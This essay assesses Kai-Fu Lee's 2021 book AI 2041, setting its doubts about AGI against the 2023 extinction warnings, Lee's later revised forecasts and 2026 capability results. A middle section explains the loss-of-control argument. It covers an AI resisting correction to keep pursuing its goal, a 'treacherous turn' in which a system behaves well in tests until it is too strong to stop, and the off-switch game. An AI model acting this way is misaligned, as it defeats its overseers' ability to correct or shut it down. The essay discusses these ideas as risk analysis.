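# AI 2041 on superintelligence and AI risk: what the 2021 book said and how it has held up

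## What AI 2041 said about superintelligence, and which dangers it put first

*AI 2041: Ten Visions for Our Future* is a book of short stories and essays about what artificial intelligence may do to daily life by 2041. Penguin Random House published it in the United States on 14 September 2021, a little over fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist turned technology investor, wrote the essays. Chen Qiufan, a Chinese science fiction writer and a former colleague of Lee's at Google, wrote the stories. The book's subjects include insurance, schooling, medicine, driving, war and work. People have long disagreed about which danger from AI should worry us most, and Lee worried more about the damage people can do with the AI they already have than about a future machine that far outstrips its makers.

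Almost everything Lee describes runs on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. A large language model is a deep-learning system that learns to predict text; the best known in 2021 was OpenAI's GPT-3. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks, though definitions differ and Lee's is demanding. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field.

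The singularity is a supposed point at which AI improves so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects AI to be able to do everything a human can by 2029 and predicts the singularity for 2045, four years after the period Lee's book covers.

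An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Near-term harms, such as job loss, deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio), bias, and autonomous weapons, come from AI that already exists or that people expect soon. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI maliciously or carelessly. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that pursues something its developers and users did not intend and cannot readily stop.

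### An investor's forecasts and a novelist's stories

Lee earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, held senior posts at Apple, SGI and Microsoft, ran Google China, and then started Sinovation Ventures, an investment firm in Beijing. In his introduction to *AI 2041* (Chen wrote a separate one), he offers this career as the reason to trust his forecasts. He had managed $3 billion of technology investments and knew how long a technology takes to get from an academic paper to a product. This experience qualifies him well to judge when an invention will reach the market, but less well to judge when someone will make the next one. His career also gives him a financial interest in the public feeling relaxed about AI.

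According to *Twenty Years From Now* (Parsons, 2021), Lee acknowledged in an October 2021 talk to the Computer History Museum that replacing people was the main selling point of 80 percent of the AI companies Sinovation backs. That is hard to reconcile with *The Art of AI*, a 2020 Project Syndicate interview in which the interviewer said Lee had reported that only a few of Sinovation's roughly forty AI investments would threaten jobs.

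For the book, Lee drew up what he calls a technology map, showing when each technology would mature, how long it would take to gather the data, how easily companies in each industry could build a product, and what regulation or other obstacles might get in the way. Chen invented characters and plots to fit the map. After each of the ten stories, Lee explains the technology and what it could mean for society.

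Lee complains in his introduction that people learn about AI from films, news of freak accidents, and famous people whose expertise lies in business, physics or politics. He mentions talk of an AI bubble, human cyborgs and an "AI-driven apocalypse", and calls such predictions "usually speculative or exaggerated". *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live* (Lee, 2021), an extract that *Time* printed on publication day, repeated this judgement, which evidence could disprove.

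Chen wrote that he had decided from the beginning to challenge the stereotype of the dystopian AI story, in which the future is irrevocably bleak, and that he and Lee wanted to imagine a future they would like to live in. According to Parsons, Lee shared this aim because he thought too much negativity could turn bad outcomes into a self-fulfilling prophecy. Neither reason is evidence that AI will turn out well, so the endings of the stories should carry no weight in a dispute over how dangerous AI is.

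### The 80 percent rule

Lee's stories include only technologies that he thought had a better than 80 percent chance of arriving by 2041. His list had more than seventy innovations, according to *Exploring Humanity's Many Possible AI Futures*, Robbins's (2021) review for the magazine *The World of Chinese*. Lee also set out to avoid speculating about fundamental breakthroughs and to extrapolate mostly from existing technology. He thought this left plenty to write about because he estimated that AI had penetrated less than 10 percent of industries.

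AGI met neither condition. Lee believed it needed fundamental breakthroughs, which he had ruled out, and he thought it unlikely by 2041, well below the required 80 percent likelihood. These conditions excluded it from the stories regardless of how dangerous it might be. Even a 60 percent chance would have been too low. The absence of superintelligence from all ten stories therefore shows only that Lee thought its arrival less than 80 percent likely.

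The rule also sorts technologies only by how likely they are, not by how much is at stake. That suits a picture of the most probable future better than a survey of dangers, which would normally discuss a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

### A dozen breakthroughs in twenty years

Lee did give his reasons for doubting AGI, in the analysis after the third story, "Twin Sparrows", about two orphaned boys who have AI companions as tutors. Having explained GPT-3, he asks whether deep learning will eventually become AGI, which he describes as "matching human intelligence in every way". He does not believe it will happen by 2041. His argument goes like this:

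1. Researchers had made little progress on several parts of human intelligence, or did not even understand them. Lee names creativity, strategic thinking, reasoning, counterfactual thinking (working out what would have happened had things gone otherwise), emotions and consciousness.
2. Solving these problems would probably take a dozen more breakthroughs like deep learning.
3. The field had produced one such breakthrough in over sixty years.
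4. A dozen in the next twenty years is therefore unlikely.

At a rate of one breakthrough in sixty years, twenty years would bring a third of one, so researchers would have to work thirty-six times faster to reach twelve. Lee concluded only that this was "unlikely", which was sensible, because his rate rests on a single case and his dozen is a guess. His argument also assumes that twelve separate discoveries are needed. If one method turned out to supply several of the missing abilities, fewer would be needed.

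His standard for AGI includes emotions and consciousness, so a system that could do every office job and all scientific research but felt nothing would not meet it. Many people would call that system AGI, and its ability to do harm would not depend on whether it had feelings.

The full passage comes from Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes*, which readers compile, so the wording may not be exact. The review blog Mal Warwick on Books separately quotes Lee's statement that he doesn't expect AGI by 2041 and the list of six abilities, and the wording matches. Only the Goodreads version includes the figure of a dozen. The reasoning behind it is certainly Lee's, because he had already given most of it to Project Syndicate in 2020.

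In that interview Lee said that superintelligence was "not possible based on current technologies", that there were no known algorithms for AGI, and that engineers had no clear route to it. He said it would take a series of advances, each at least as large as deep learning. He listed learning across many domains, learning independent of any domain, natural-language understanding, common sense, planning, and learning from a few examples. Emotionally intelligent robots might also need self-awareness, humour, love, empathy and an appreciation of beauty. He said he could not guarantee that scientists would fail, but he believed AGI and superintelligence were "still many decades away". He thought AGI was overhyped and said that it "creates unnecessary fear among people".

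Natural-language understanding is on the 2020 list but not the one in the book. Lee may have meant both lists only as examples, but he had clearly come to credit deep learning with part of an ability he had earlier expected to need a new discovery. In *How AI Will Advance In The Next Two Decades*, Gardels's interview with him about the book for *Noema* magazine, he said deep learning had shown that it could master some notion of context, though not in the way people do. He still counted one great breakthrough in sixty years.

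### Narcissism and the singularity

Lee also thought AGI was the wrong goal. In the Goodreads version of the chapter, he calls the "obsession with AGI" a narcissistic human tendency to treat ourselves as the gold standard. He told Gardels that comparing everything to humans is "somewhat narcissistic, if natural". He argued that machines and people think differently, and that AI will outperform people at more and more tasks while people remain better at others. He thought developers would do better to look for useful applications than to ask when AI will match humans.

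This is reasonable advice for developers, but it does little to ease fears, because a machine could be dangerous without resembling a person, and one that reasons very differently from people might be harder to predict.

The book discusses the singularity last, at the end of the analysis that follows the tenth story. In his own summary of *AI 2041*, recorded for the Next Big Idea Club, Lee rejects the assumption he attributes to believers in superintelligence and the singularity that exponentially faster computers will produce exponentially smarter AI. He argues that somebody must also discover how to teach a machine creativity, common sense and love, which nobody knows how to do because nobody knows how the human brain does it. His case against the singularity and his case against AGI by 2041 therefore both depend on the premise that more computing power can't make up for missing ideas.

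He had also told Project Syndicate that self-driving cars will not suddenly "wake up" and band together into a superintelligent network. That is true, but it addresses only the version of the worry seen in films, since an AI system does not have to wake up to pursue a goal that its makers chose badly.

### Weapons, work, fakes, bias and privacy

Lee's list of perils, as quoted by Goodreads readers, is AI biases, security risks, deepfakes, privacy infringements, autonomous weapons and job displacement. He blames them on "humans who use AI maliciously or carelessly", not on AI. In our terms, he treats them all as misuse, and his list leaves out loss of control. He adds that human creativity, courage and love overcame these problems in all ten stories, as Chen had intended.

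One of the book's themes fits that scheme poorly. The first story is about an insurance program that steers a family's behaviour through a set of apps, and Lee introduces it as an example of AI that single-mindedly optimises a goal and causes harm as a side effect. He explains that engineers give a system an objective function, the quantity it must maximise, which leaves out most of what people care about. People who fear loss of control start from the same mechanism but imagine a far more capable system. Lee limits his concern to the company that picked the goal, usually clicks or revenue, and proposes better goals and some regulation as the remedy.

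The book also discusses existential danger. The heading of its seventh analysis, which follows a story called "Quantum Genocide", includes the words "Autonomous weapons and existential threat". In *The Third Revolution in Warfare*, an essay for *The Atlantic* adapted from the book, Lee (2021) applies the phrase "existential threat" to nuclear weapons, which the certainty of retaliation has kept in check. He argues that autonomous weapons lack this deterrent because nobody may be able to trace a surprise attack. States or terrorists could set off an exchange that escalates very fast, perhaps to nuclear war, and he calls this prospect an "existential disaster". He ranks autonomous weapons as the AI application that most clearly threatens humanity.

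So Lee accepted in 2021 that AI could help bring about a catastrophe on the largest scale. In his account, people start it and the machines make it worse, partly because they lack the common sense to grasp the consequences of what they do.

### Three claims that can come apart

Lee's position is strongest as an argument about where effort can do some good. Nobody in 2021 had a design for a superintelligence, so nobody could test a safeguard against one, but researchers could already study drones, deepfakes and biased software. People generally make a technology safe after they have begun to use it. Lee's favourite example is the circuit breaker, which engineers invented after electricity had started to kill people. Public attention is also limited, and fears of superintelligence taken from films draw it away from weapons that he thought a hobbyist could already build.

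That case runs together three claims:

- AGI is far off. This is a forecast, and events can refute it.
- Fear of AGI is exaggerated. Distance alone does not establish this. A danger forty years away may still deserve fear if it is grave enough, and Lee admitted in 2020 that he could not rule out the breakthroughs. The circuit breaker is no help here either, since it presupposes survivors who can learn from the first accidents.
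- Other dangers deserve attention first. This could hold even if AGI came early, provided the nearer harms were large and easier to prevent. It could also fail with AGI still decades away, if making such a system safe took decades of preparation.

Reviewers at the time discussed the last of these and said little about the forecast. Robbins's mostly favourable review credits Lee with directing attention to privacy violations, deepfakes, manipulation, inequality and killing machines. He finds some of Lee's remedies fanciful. He also notes that the book leaves out corrupt and self-serving tyrants who use AI to entrench themselves, but he raises no similar complaint about its treatment of superintelligence.

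Hernandez is much harsher in *The Digital Age of Enlightenment*, a review for the online magazine *Blood Knife* with an accusation of "AI boosterism" in its subtitle. He draws his evidence from the book's stories. In "The Job Savior", a universal basic income leads to mass depression and drug addiction, legislators repeal it, and the unemployed end up in fake jobs in a virtual world. Elsewhere in the book, an algorithm scores people's compassion through a wristband. Hernandez says other writers could have turned the same material into dystopias, and he sees capitalism as the villain. He also mentions a murderous supercomputer, but it comes from a Harlan Ellison story.

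## The 2023 extinction warnings, and how Lee's view changed

The people who took superintelligence most seriously in 2021 relied on arguments rather than films. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out his in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set out his in *Human Compatible* (2019). Lee's complaint that most of the famous voices on AI came from business, physics or politics might just apply to Bostrom, but it doesn't apply to Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI. One professor doesn't refute Lee, who did write "most", but his introduction responded to weaker opponents than Bostrom and Russell.

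### A goal that is slightly wrong

The argument starts from the objective function, which Lee himself explains after his insurance story. In outline:

1. Engineers cannot write down everything people care about, so the goal they give a machine will be slightly wrong. Russell compares them to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.
2. When a weak system has a slightly wrong goal, the damage is limited and someone fixes it. A more capable system can find more extreme ways to reach the goal, including ways nobody thought to forbid.
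3. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, keeps the same goal and gains resources. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is dead. Nobody has to program in a fear of death.
4. A system that plans better than its makers might therefore resist their attempts to correct it, and succeed.

Bostrom adds that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, since a very capable system could in principle pursue almost anything. He also warns that good behaviour in tests may prove little. A system that could foresee being corrected would do best to behave well until it was too strong to stop. He calls the change in behaviour that follows a "treacherous turn". This risk is the reason for the demand that researchers solve the problem before such a machine exists.

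Russell thinks there may be a technical answer, which is to build machines that are unsure what people want. He and three Berkeley colleagues worked through a toy version in a 2017 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person veto it. The robot does not know U, the value of the action to that person. Acting at once is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth zero. Proposing the action is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, because the person vetoes the bad actions. Proposing is therefore never worth less than either of the other options.

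Suppose the robot puts a 60 percent chance on U being +10 and a 40 percent chance on −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while deferring is worth 6. A robot that is certain U is positive gains nothing by letting a person switch it off. Russell sees this as the danger of giving machines fixed goals. The result also assumes that the person judges U correctly. If people often veto good actions, the robot may do better by ignoring them.

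The general argument is conditional and gives no date. Methodical critics consider the third step the weakest because it assumes that the system pursues one goal consistently across many situations, which a program trained to predict text does not necessarily do.

### A letter in March and a sentence in May

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter. Its signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories included Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. They worried about losing control of civilisation, and also about propaganda and lost jobs, which were on Lee's own list of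 risks. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the second text, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories include Bengio; Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him; Bill Gates; and the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*.

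The statement was a single sentence, so it could attract people who would never have agreed on a policy. That brevity was also a weakness, because signers did not have to give a probability, a date or a remedy, or commit to putting extinction ahead of other dangers. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that industry and governments should confront the threat to human existence while also dealing with malicious use and misinformation.

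Neither Lee nor Chen appears to have signed either text, though the evidence is indirect. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported more than 370 signatories to the May statement and identified the Chinese signatories as Ya-Qin Zhang, Xianyuan Zhan and Zeng Yi. Others could have signed later, but Lee wrote about both texts that summer as an outside observer.

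Zhang, who had succeeded Lee as head of Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, joined Bengio, Russell and the computer scientist Andrew Yao that October in convening a meeting near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records the participants' warning that uncontrolled development of the most advanced AI could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity". Scientists from China therefore shared the worry, including one with experience similar to Lee's.

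The laboratories also published warnings. OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, in February 2023, that it would operate as if the risks were existential. In March, Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. In July, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence, which it thought could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. It admitted that it had no solution yet.

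A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and strict rules can hurt its smaller rivals. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, raised the second point on a Davos panel with Lee in January 2024. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said he could almost feel the lobbying money in Washington behind proposals that would burden open-source developers. These commercial motives are a good reason to be wary of what the laboratories recommend, but they explain Bengio's and Hinton's warnings less well, since Bengio was a university professor and Hinton had just left Google to speak freely.

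### More fear, or more people willing to say so?

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, and again in the autumn of 2023, after both texts had come out. The first survey received 738 replies from people who had published at leading AI conferences. The second, which also included people who had published in journals, received 2,778.

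In both years, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5 percent, while the median was 10 percent when the question specified that this would happen because people could not control the AI. The second outcome is a specific case of the first and should not be more likely, so neither figure is a precise estimate. Only around one in six of the people invited replied. Still, the questions were worded the same way both times, and the medians did not change after what was, up to then, the field's most public year of warnings.

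In the second survey, the researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, down from 2060 in the first. That is a large shift for surveys a little over a year apart. The date for machines that could fully automate every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The answers to the two questions in the second survey were still 69 years apart, which is more than either date moved.

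So researchers in general already had this fear in 2022, but they later came to expect the technology sooner, and the best-known among them spoke more openly. Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. The organisers of the May statement, quoted by DW, wrote that it could be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and they meant their one-sentence statement to make this easier.

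By 2026 some of the warnings had become more specific. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *壹快评｜盖茨、奥尔特曼、马斯克，为何都在担忧这件事* (何, 2026), a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Amodei called for a slowdown in September and that Altman and Musk agreed. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10 percent. His estimate is one person's judgement, but it covers a much shorter period than most of the survey questions.

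In November, Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. He also wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. He opposes a general pause. The 2023 letter called for a longer stop but gave much less detail on how to enforce it.

Gates, a signatory, separates the long-term worry from the immediate one. In a CBS podcast that 虎嗅网's *盖茨再“吹哨”* (2026) published in Chinese, he said AI was undoubtedly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He also said that existing models do not threaten extinction, and described that threat as an extrapolation to a future without adequate controls. He said the risks that were already real were disrupted employment and attacks on critical infrastructure.

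### Lee revises his dates

Lee first responded at length in his foreword to the paperback of *AI 2041*, written in the summer of 2023. He compares ChatGPT to a volcano and admits he had not known "how explosive it would be". He describes the March letter and quotes the May statement in full, without saying whether he agrees with either, then turns to autonomous weapons, disinformation, unemployment and AI's use of electricity and water. Later, when discussing regulation, he writes that calls for moratoriums are "not practically enforceable nor actionable", but that they do put AI safety on the agenda.

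Lee's main point in the new paperback edition of his book with Chen is that nobody had attained AGI and that AI did not need to reach it to have colossal effects on the economy. This defends his priorities better than the forecast did, because it holds whether AGI is five years away or fifty. But it doesn't answer the May statement, because large effects from today's AI don't make a later danger any smaller. The paperback also reprints the 2021 introduction unchanged, so the claim that most self-styled thought leaders are not experts in AI appears a few pages after Hinton, Hassabis and Russell are named among the people worried about extinction.

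That same year Lee told TIME that "by some measures" AGI had already arrived and that by others it was "within grasp". In 2018 he had thought it was decades away. The dangers he named were new weapons, new ways of harming people, and misinformation spread for profit or "evil intent", which are all forms of misuse. He had also just launched 01.AI, a company that builds large language models. As an investor he already had reason to want the public to be relaxed about AI, and the new company also gave him a reason to talk up what the models could do.

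At Davos in January 2024, Lee said he was less interested in whether AI worked like a human brain than in the products people could build with it. During an argument about open-source models, he also said he was "absolutely against regulation", according to an automatically generated transcript. He softened his position within a month.

The fullest record of Lee's change of mind is an interview from 13 February (Economic Club of New York, 2024). The interviewer asked how someone with his experience could have been caught off guard. Lee replied that the third chapter of *AI 2041* had correctly described what generative AI would do, but he hadn't expected it so soon. He had found it "inconceivable" that AGI could emerge from training a system to predict the next word across the world's data. "I thought five or six more huge breakthroughs were needed," he said, and added that OpenAI had been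 proved right.

The book's figure was a dozen breakthroughs. The difference hardly matters, since at Lee's old rate of one breakthrough in sixty years, even five would take three centuries. The more important change is that he gave up the premise that somebody had to discover each missing ability separately, on which he had based his case against both AGI by 2041 and the singularity.

He was less careful about how far AI had come. He told the same audience that AI had gone from human level to "super, super, superhuman intelligence" in two years, and that the best system had an IQ of roughly 300, though he conceded the measure was "not IQ exactly". At Davos he had based a similar claim on scores in a test he called roughly a measure of intelligence. A high score on such a test can show that a program knows more facts than any one person, but not that it can do a person's job. Lee's statements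 about what AI has already achieved are a poor guide to when he expects AGI.

Lee went further on risk than he had in the foreword. He called the existential threats from AI "legitimate problems", though he mentioned them only to set them aside for an audience that had come to hear about business. In 2020 he had said that AGI "creates unnecessary fear". He said he would support a pause if someone could implement it and reliably detect violations. But he thought this impossible, because AI has no equivalent of the fissile material that inspectors can look for, and he dismissed the idea of chips that shut themselves off as science fiction. He did not trust companies to regulate themselves voluntarily, because he thought greed would lead them to rationalise what they did. He preferred that governments enforce existing laws, such as those against fraud, and require self-regulation with measurable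 standards and penalties.

When Lee imagined a system with an IQ of 500 or 800, he described the danger of one or two companies controlling it. He wanted open-source models so that many people could study and adjust them. Bostrom and Russell would ask whether the companies could control such a system at all. Open release doesn't obviously solve that problem, and it could make a dangerous system impossible to recall.

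By December 2024, Lee was giving a date for AGI. *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee* (Sun, 2024) implies 2031 in its title, but in the interview itself Lee endorses an estimate of around 2030, which he attributes to the research group Epoch AI and calls "quite reliable". He explained that AGI would take an improvement on GPT-4 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He was now forecasting by extending a trend, whereas in 2021 he had counted the discoveries still needed. He still thought that AI might never do everything people can do, and he told his own researchers to avoid overly ambitious AGI experiments.

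Lee gave a definition at a conference in Kazakhstan in October 2025, where he said he expected AI to be better than 90 percent of people at 90 percent of tasks in about five years, according to Kabar's *AI will surpass 90% of people in five years* (2025). This is much less demanding than the book's "matching human intelligence in every way", which included emotions and consciousness. The new definition therefore explains some of the move from "many decades" to 2030, but not all of it, because Lee has said repeatedly that progress surprised him.

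He also came closer than before to the warnings of 2023. He said the big companies "really do not pay attention to the development of safe, controllable models" and were moving too fast to test them properly. He thought this could cause a large-scale crisis that would sober the industry, which repeats his earlier idea of a circuit breaker. But people were still in control in both of the bad futures he went on to describe. In one, bad actors use a superintelligent model, and in the other, such a model helps a government control society as in *1984*.

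### What Lee said in 2026

In 2025 Lee recorded a podcast with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell that came out in May 2026. According to the published summary of *Machine Learning and Speech Recognition with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026), Lee predicts that AI will make Nobel-level discoveries within three to four years. In 2021 he had listed creativity, strategic thinking and reasoning among the abilities that researchers barely knew how to approach.

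He hasn't dropped that list entirely. In August 2026 someone asked him what people could still do once AI was far cleverer than they are. IT之家's *李开复：AI时代人的优势在“右脑”* (2026) reports that he said people cannot beat AI wherever there is data, but that AI still lacks a "right brain", by which he meant empathy, taste and foresight. He said no AI model could have come up with the iPhone, the reusable rocket or ChatGPT, because no data suggested they were worth trying. That is hard to reconcile with Nobel-level discoveries by the end of the decade, many of which would also begin with an idea that the existing data did not suggest.

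Most of what Lee said in public that year concerned companies and jobs. In *靠什么赢在AI时代* (2026), an essay for the *People's Daily*, he wrote that AI would have a greater impact than any earlier industrial revolution, and advised companies to let AI analyse and recommend while a person makes the final decision. 证券时报's *零一万物李开复：AI没有办法承担责任* (2026) reports that he told an investment conference in September that AI cannot bear responsibility, so judgement must stay with people.

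Lee returned to the point on 2 December. *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that he now considered his 2019 forecast, that AI could displace about 40 percent of jobs within 15 years, very conservative, because language models and agents had advanced faster than he predicted. He called AI's inability to take accountability a "fatal flaw" and asked: "What are you going to do? Unplug the machine or remove the software?" Lee meant that unplugging a machine does not hold it to account, whereas Russell's question was whether the human in charge would still be able to unplug it. Lee's solution is a human manager who answers for what the AI workers do.

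## Does the forecast of no AGI by 2041 still stand?

Lee gave up the reasoning behind his forecast in 2024. The forecast has fifteen years left, so nobody can yet say whether it is right. His reasons are easier to judge because they were claims about how AI advances and what it lacked in 2021, and there are now five years of evidence on both.

### The odds of a dozen breakthroughs

Lee put no probability on his claim that a dozen more breakthroughs were unlikely in twenty years, so the following calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that breakthroughs arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). If λ is the number expected in a period, the chance of exactly k breakthroughs is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!.

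At Lee's rate of one breakthrough every sixty years, the expected number in twenty years, λ, is one third. The chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 28 percent. The chance of at least twelve is about 3 in 10^15.

That last figure is far too precise for a rate based on a single event. By the usual 95 percent standard, one event in sixty years is compatible with a true rate as high as one every eleven years, so the table also gives the odds at that rate.

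| Breakthroughs AGI needs | Chance in 20 years at one per 60 years | Chance in 20 years at one per 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 84% |
| 2 | 4% | 54% |
| 5 | about 1 in 38,000 | 4% |
| 12 | about 3 in 10^15 | about 1 in 2 million |

If AGI needs twelve breakthroughs, it will not arrive by 2041 at either rate. If it needs one or two, whether it arrives by then depends on the rate, which we can't determine from so short a record. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the estimate of twelve, which was a guess.

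Assuming a steady rate of discovery also favors Lee's forecast, because far more people work on AI now than in the 1960s and one discovery often makes the next one easier.

### What counts as a breakthrough?

In his interview with Project Syndicate, Lee called the missing advances "foundational scientific breakthroughs". Nobody has an agreed test for that. Three developments have done much to produce today's models, and each could go either way:

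- Scaling, which means training much larger networks on much more data.
- Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.
- Reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model works through problems at length and training rewards the attempts that reach a correct answer.

If these three advances are refinements of deep learning, today's abilities took far fewer than twelve breakthroughs, and perhaps none. If they are breakthroughs, the field went from one in sixty years to three between about 2020 and 2024, a pace that would produce twelve in twenty years. Lee's rate would have produced one twelfth of a breakthrough in those five years. Either way, his argument fails unless the hardest discoveries are all still to come, which is possible but is not what the book argues.

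Lee's own history of deep learning suggests that refining old ideas can produce major advances. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, he explains that researchers were discussing convolutional neural networks, the kind that recognise images, in the 1980s, but lacked the data and computing power to show what the networks could do until about 2012. The one breakthrough he counts was therefore an old idea. That should have made him less sure that the next advance needed a new one, though it doesn't prove that scale can replace ideas, since somebody had to think of the networks first.

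Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, attributes recent progress to training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, giving models more computing time to answer, and surrounding them with software that lets them act as agents. In 2025 he predicted that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. None of them is obviously as large a discovery as deep learning.

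### Reasoning and creativity

The book's list of six missing abilities allows a more direct test, and reasoning and creativity are the easiest to check.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about distances. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős believed that no arrangement does much better, so that for every positive ε the number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model found arrangements that exceed n^(1+δ) for a fixed positive δ. It replaced the grid with lattices from much larger number systems and projected their points onto the plane. In a version that mathematicians later simplified, δ is about 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed positive δ refutes the conjecture.

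*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026) discusses what the result implies about AI. Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Timothy Gowers notes that nobody intervened once the model had the question. The result seems to show as much reasoning ability as Lee could have asked for.

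The evidence on creativity is less clear. Thomas Bloom was a little less impressed when he learned that the proof was a counterexample, and less again when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own construction. He thinks people missed it because it was unlikely that a good mathematician would spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with an approach that looked unpromising, and also know the relevant number theory. Gowers first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished. He was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. Even so, he expects any remaining gap between mathematicians and AI to be one of efficiency rather than something AI can't do at all.

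Erdős's problems may also suit AI unusually well. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes mathematicians trying to work out what makes them different. But Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Lee's 2021 claim that researchers had barely begun to model creativity is out of date, even if models have yet to show the kind of creativity that founds a new subject.

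### Strategic and counterfactual thinking

In their summary of the book, Lee and Chen list strategic thinking and analysis among the jobs AI cannot do. Models now do well at both when someone else sets the goal. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 percent of runs at its base difficulty.

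Research is a better test than a game. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts a set of eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data. The models and experts designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, meaning it reached a comparable score in less than half the computing time. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead is fairly secure but its size is uncertain. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

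Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but none of the human submissions did either, so the result doesn't clearly support Lee.

The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency roughly halved when the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, but that is too few problems to be sure of the drop.

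Most jobs have no scoring method. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work from the research group Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. In October the two leading models averaged 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November. None of the six met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, as Epoch's staff do.

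These results are compatible because *TasteVal* supplies the problem, while Epoch's tasks leave the worker to define more of it. Jaffe and Sherburn say they did not test the choice of problems worth solving. That choice is a large part of what people usually mean by strategy, and on this point the book's doubt is still somewhat justified.

Counterfactual thinking has no comparable test. The nearest is another experiment in *TasteVal*, in which models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. Guessing that each score would match the previous one gave an average error of 0.61 on the researchers' scale, of which random variation alone accounts for at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half the gap between those two figures, and at the current pace, later models would close 90 percent of it around October 2030. Predicting the result of an upcoming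 experiment is easier than working out what would have happened if the past had been different, but both require a model of cause and effect.

### Emotions and consciousness

No result in mathematics or AI research shows that a machine feels anything, so the status of the last two items on Lee's list hasn't changed since 2021. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. Because the book's definition of AGI requires consciousness, Lee's forecast could still be correct even if AI did every job in the economy by 2041, but we would then learn very little about the world from it.

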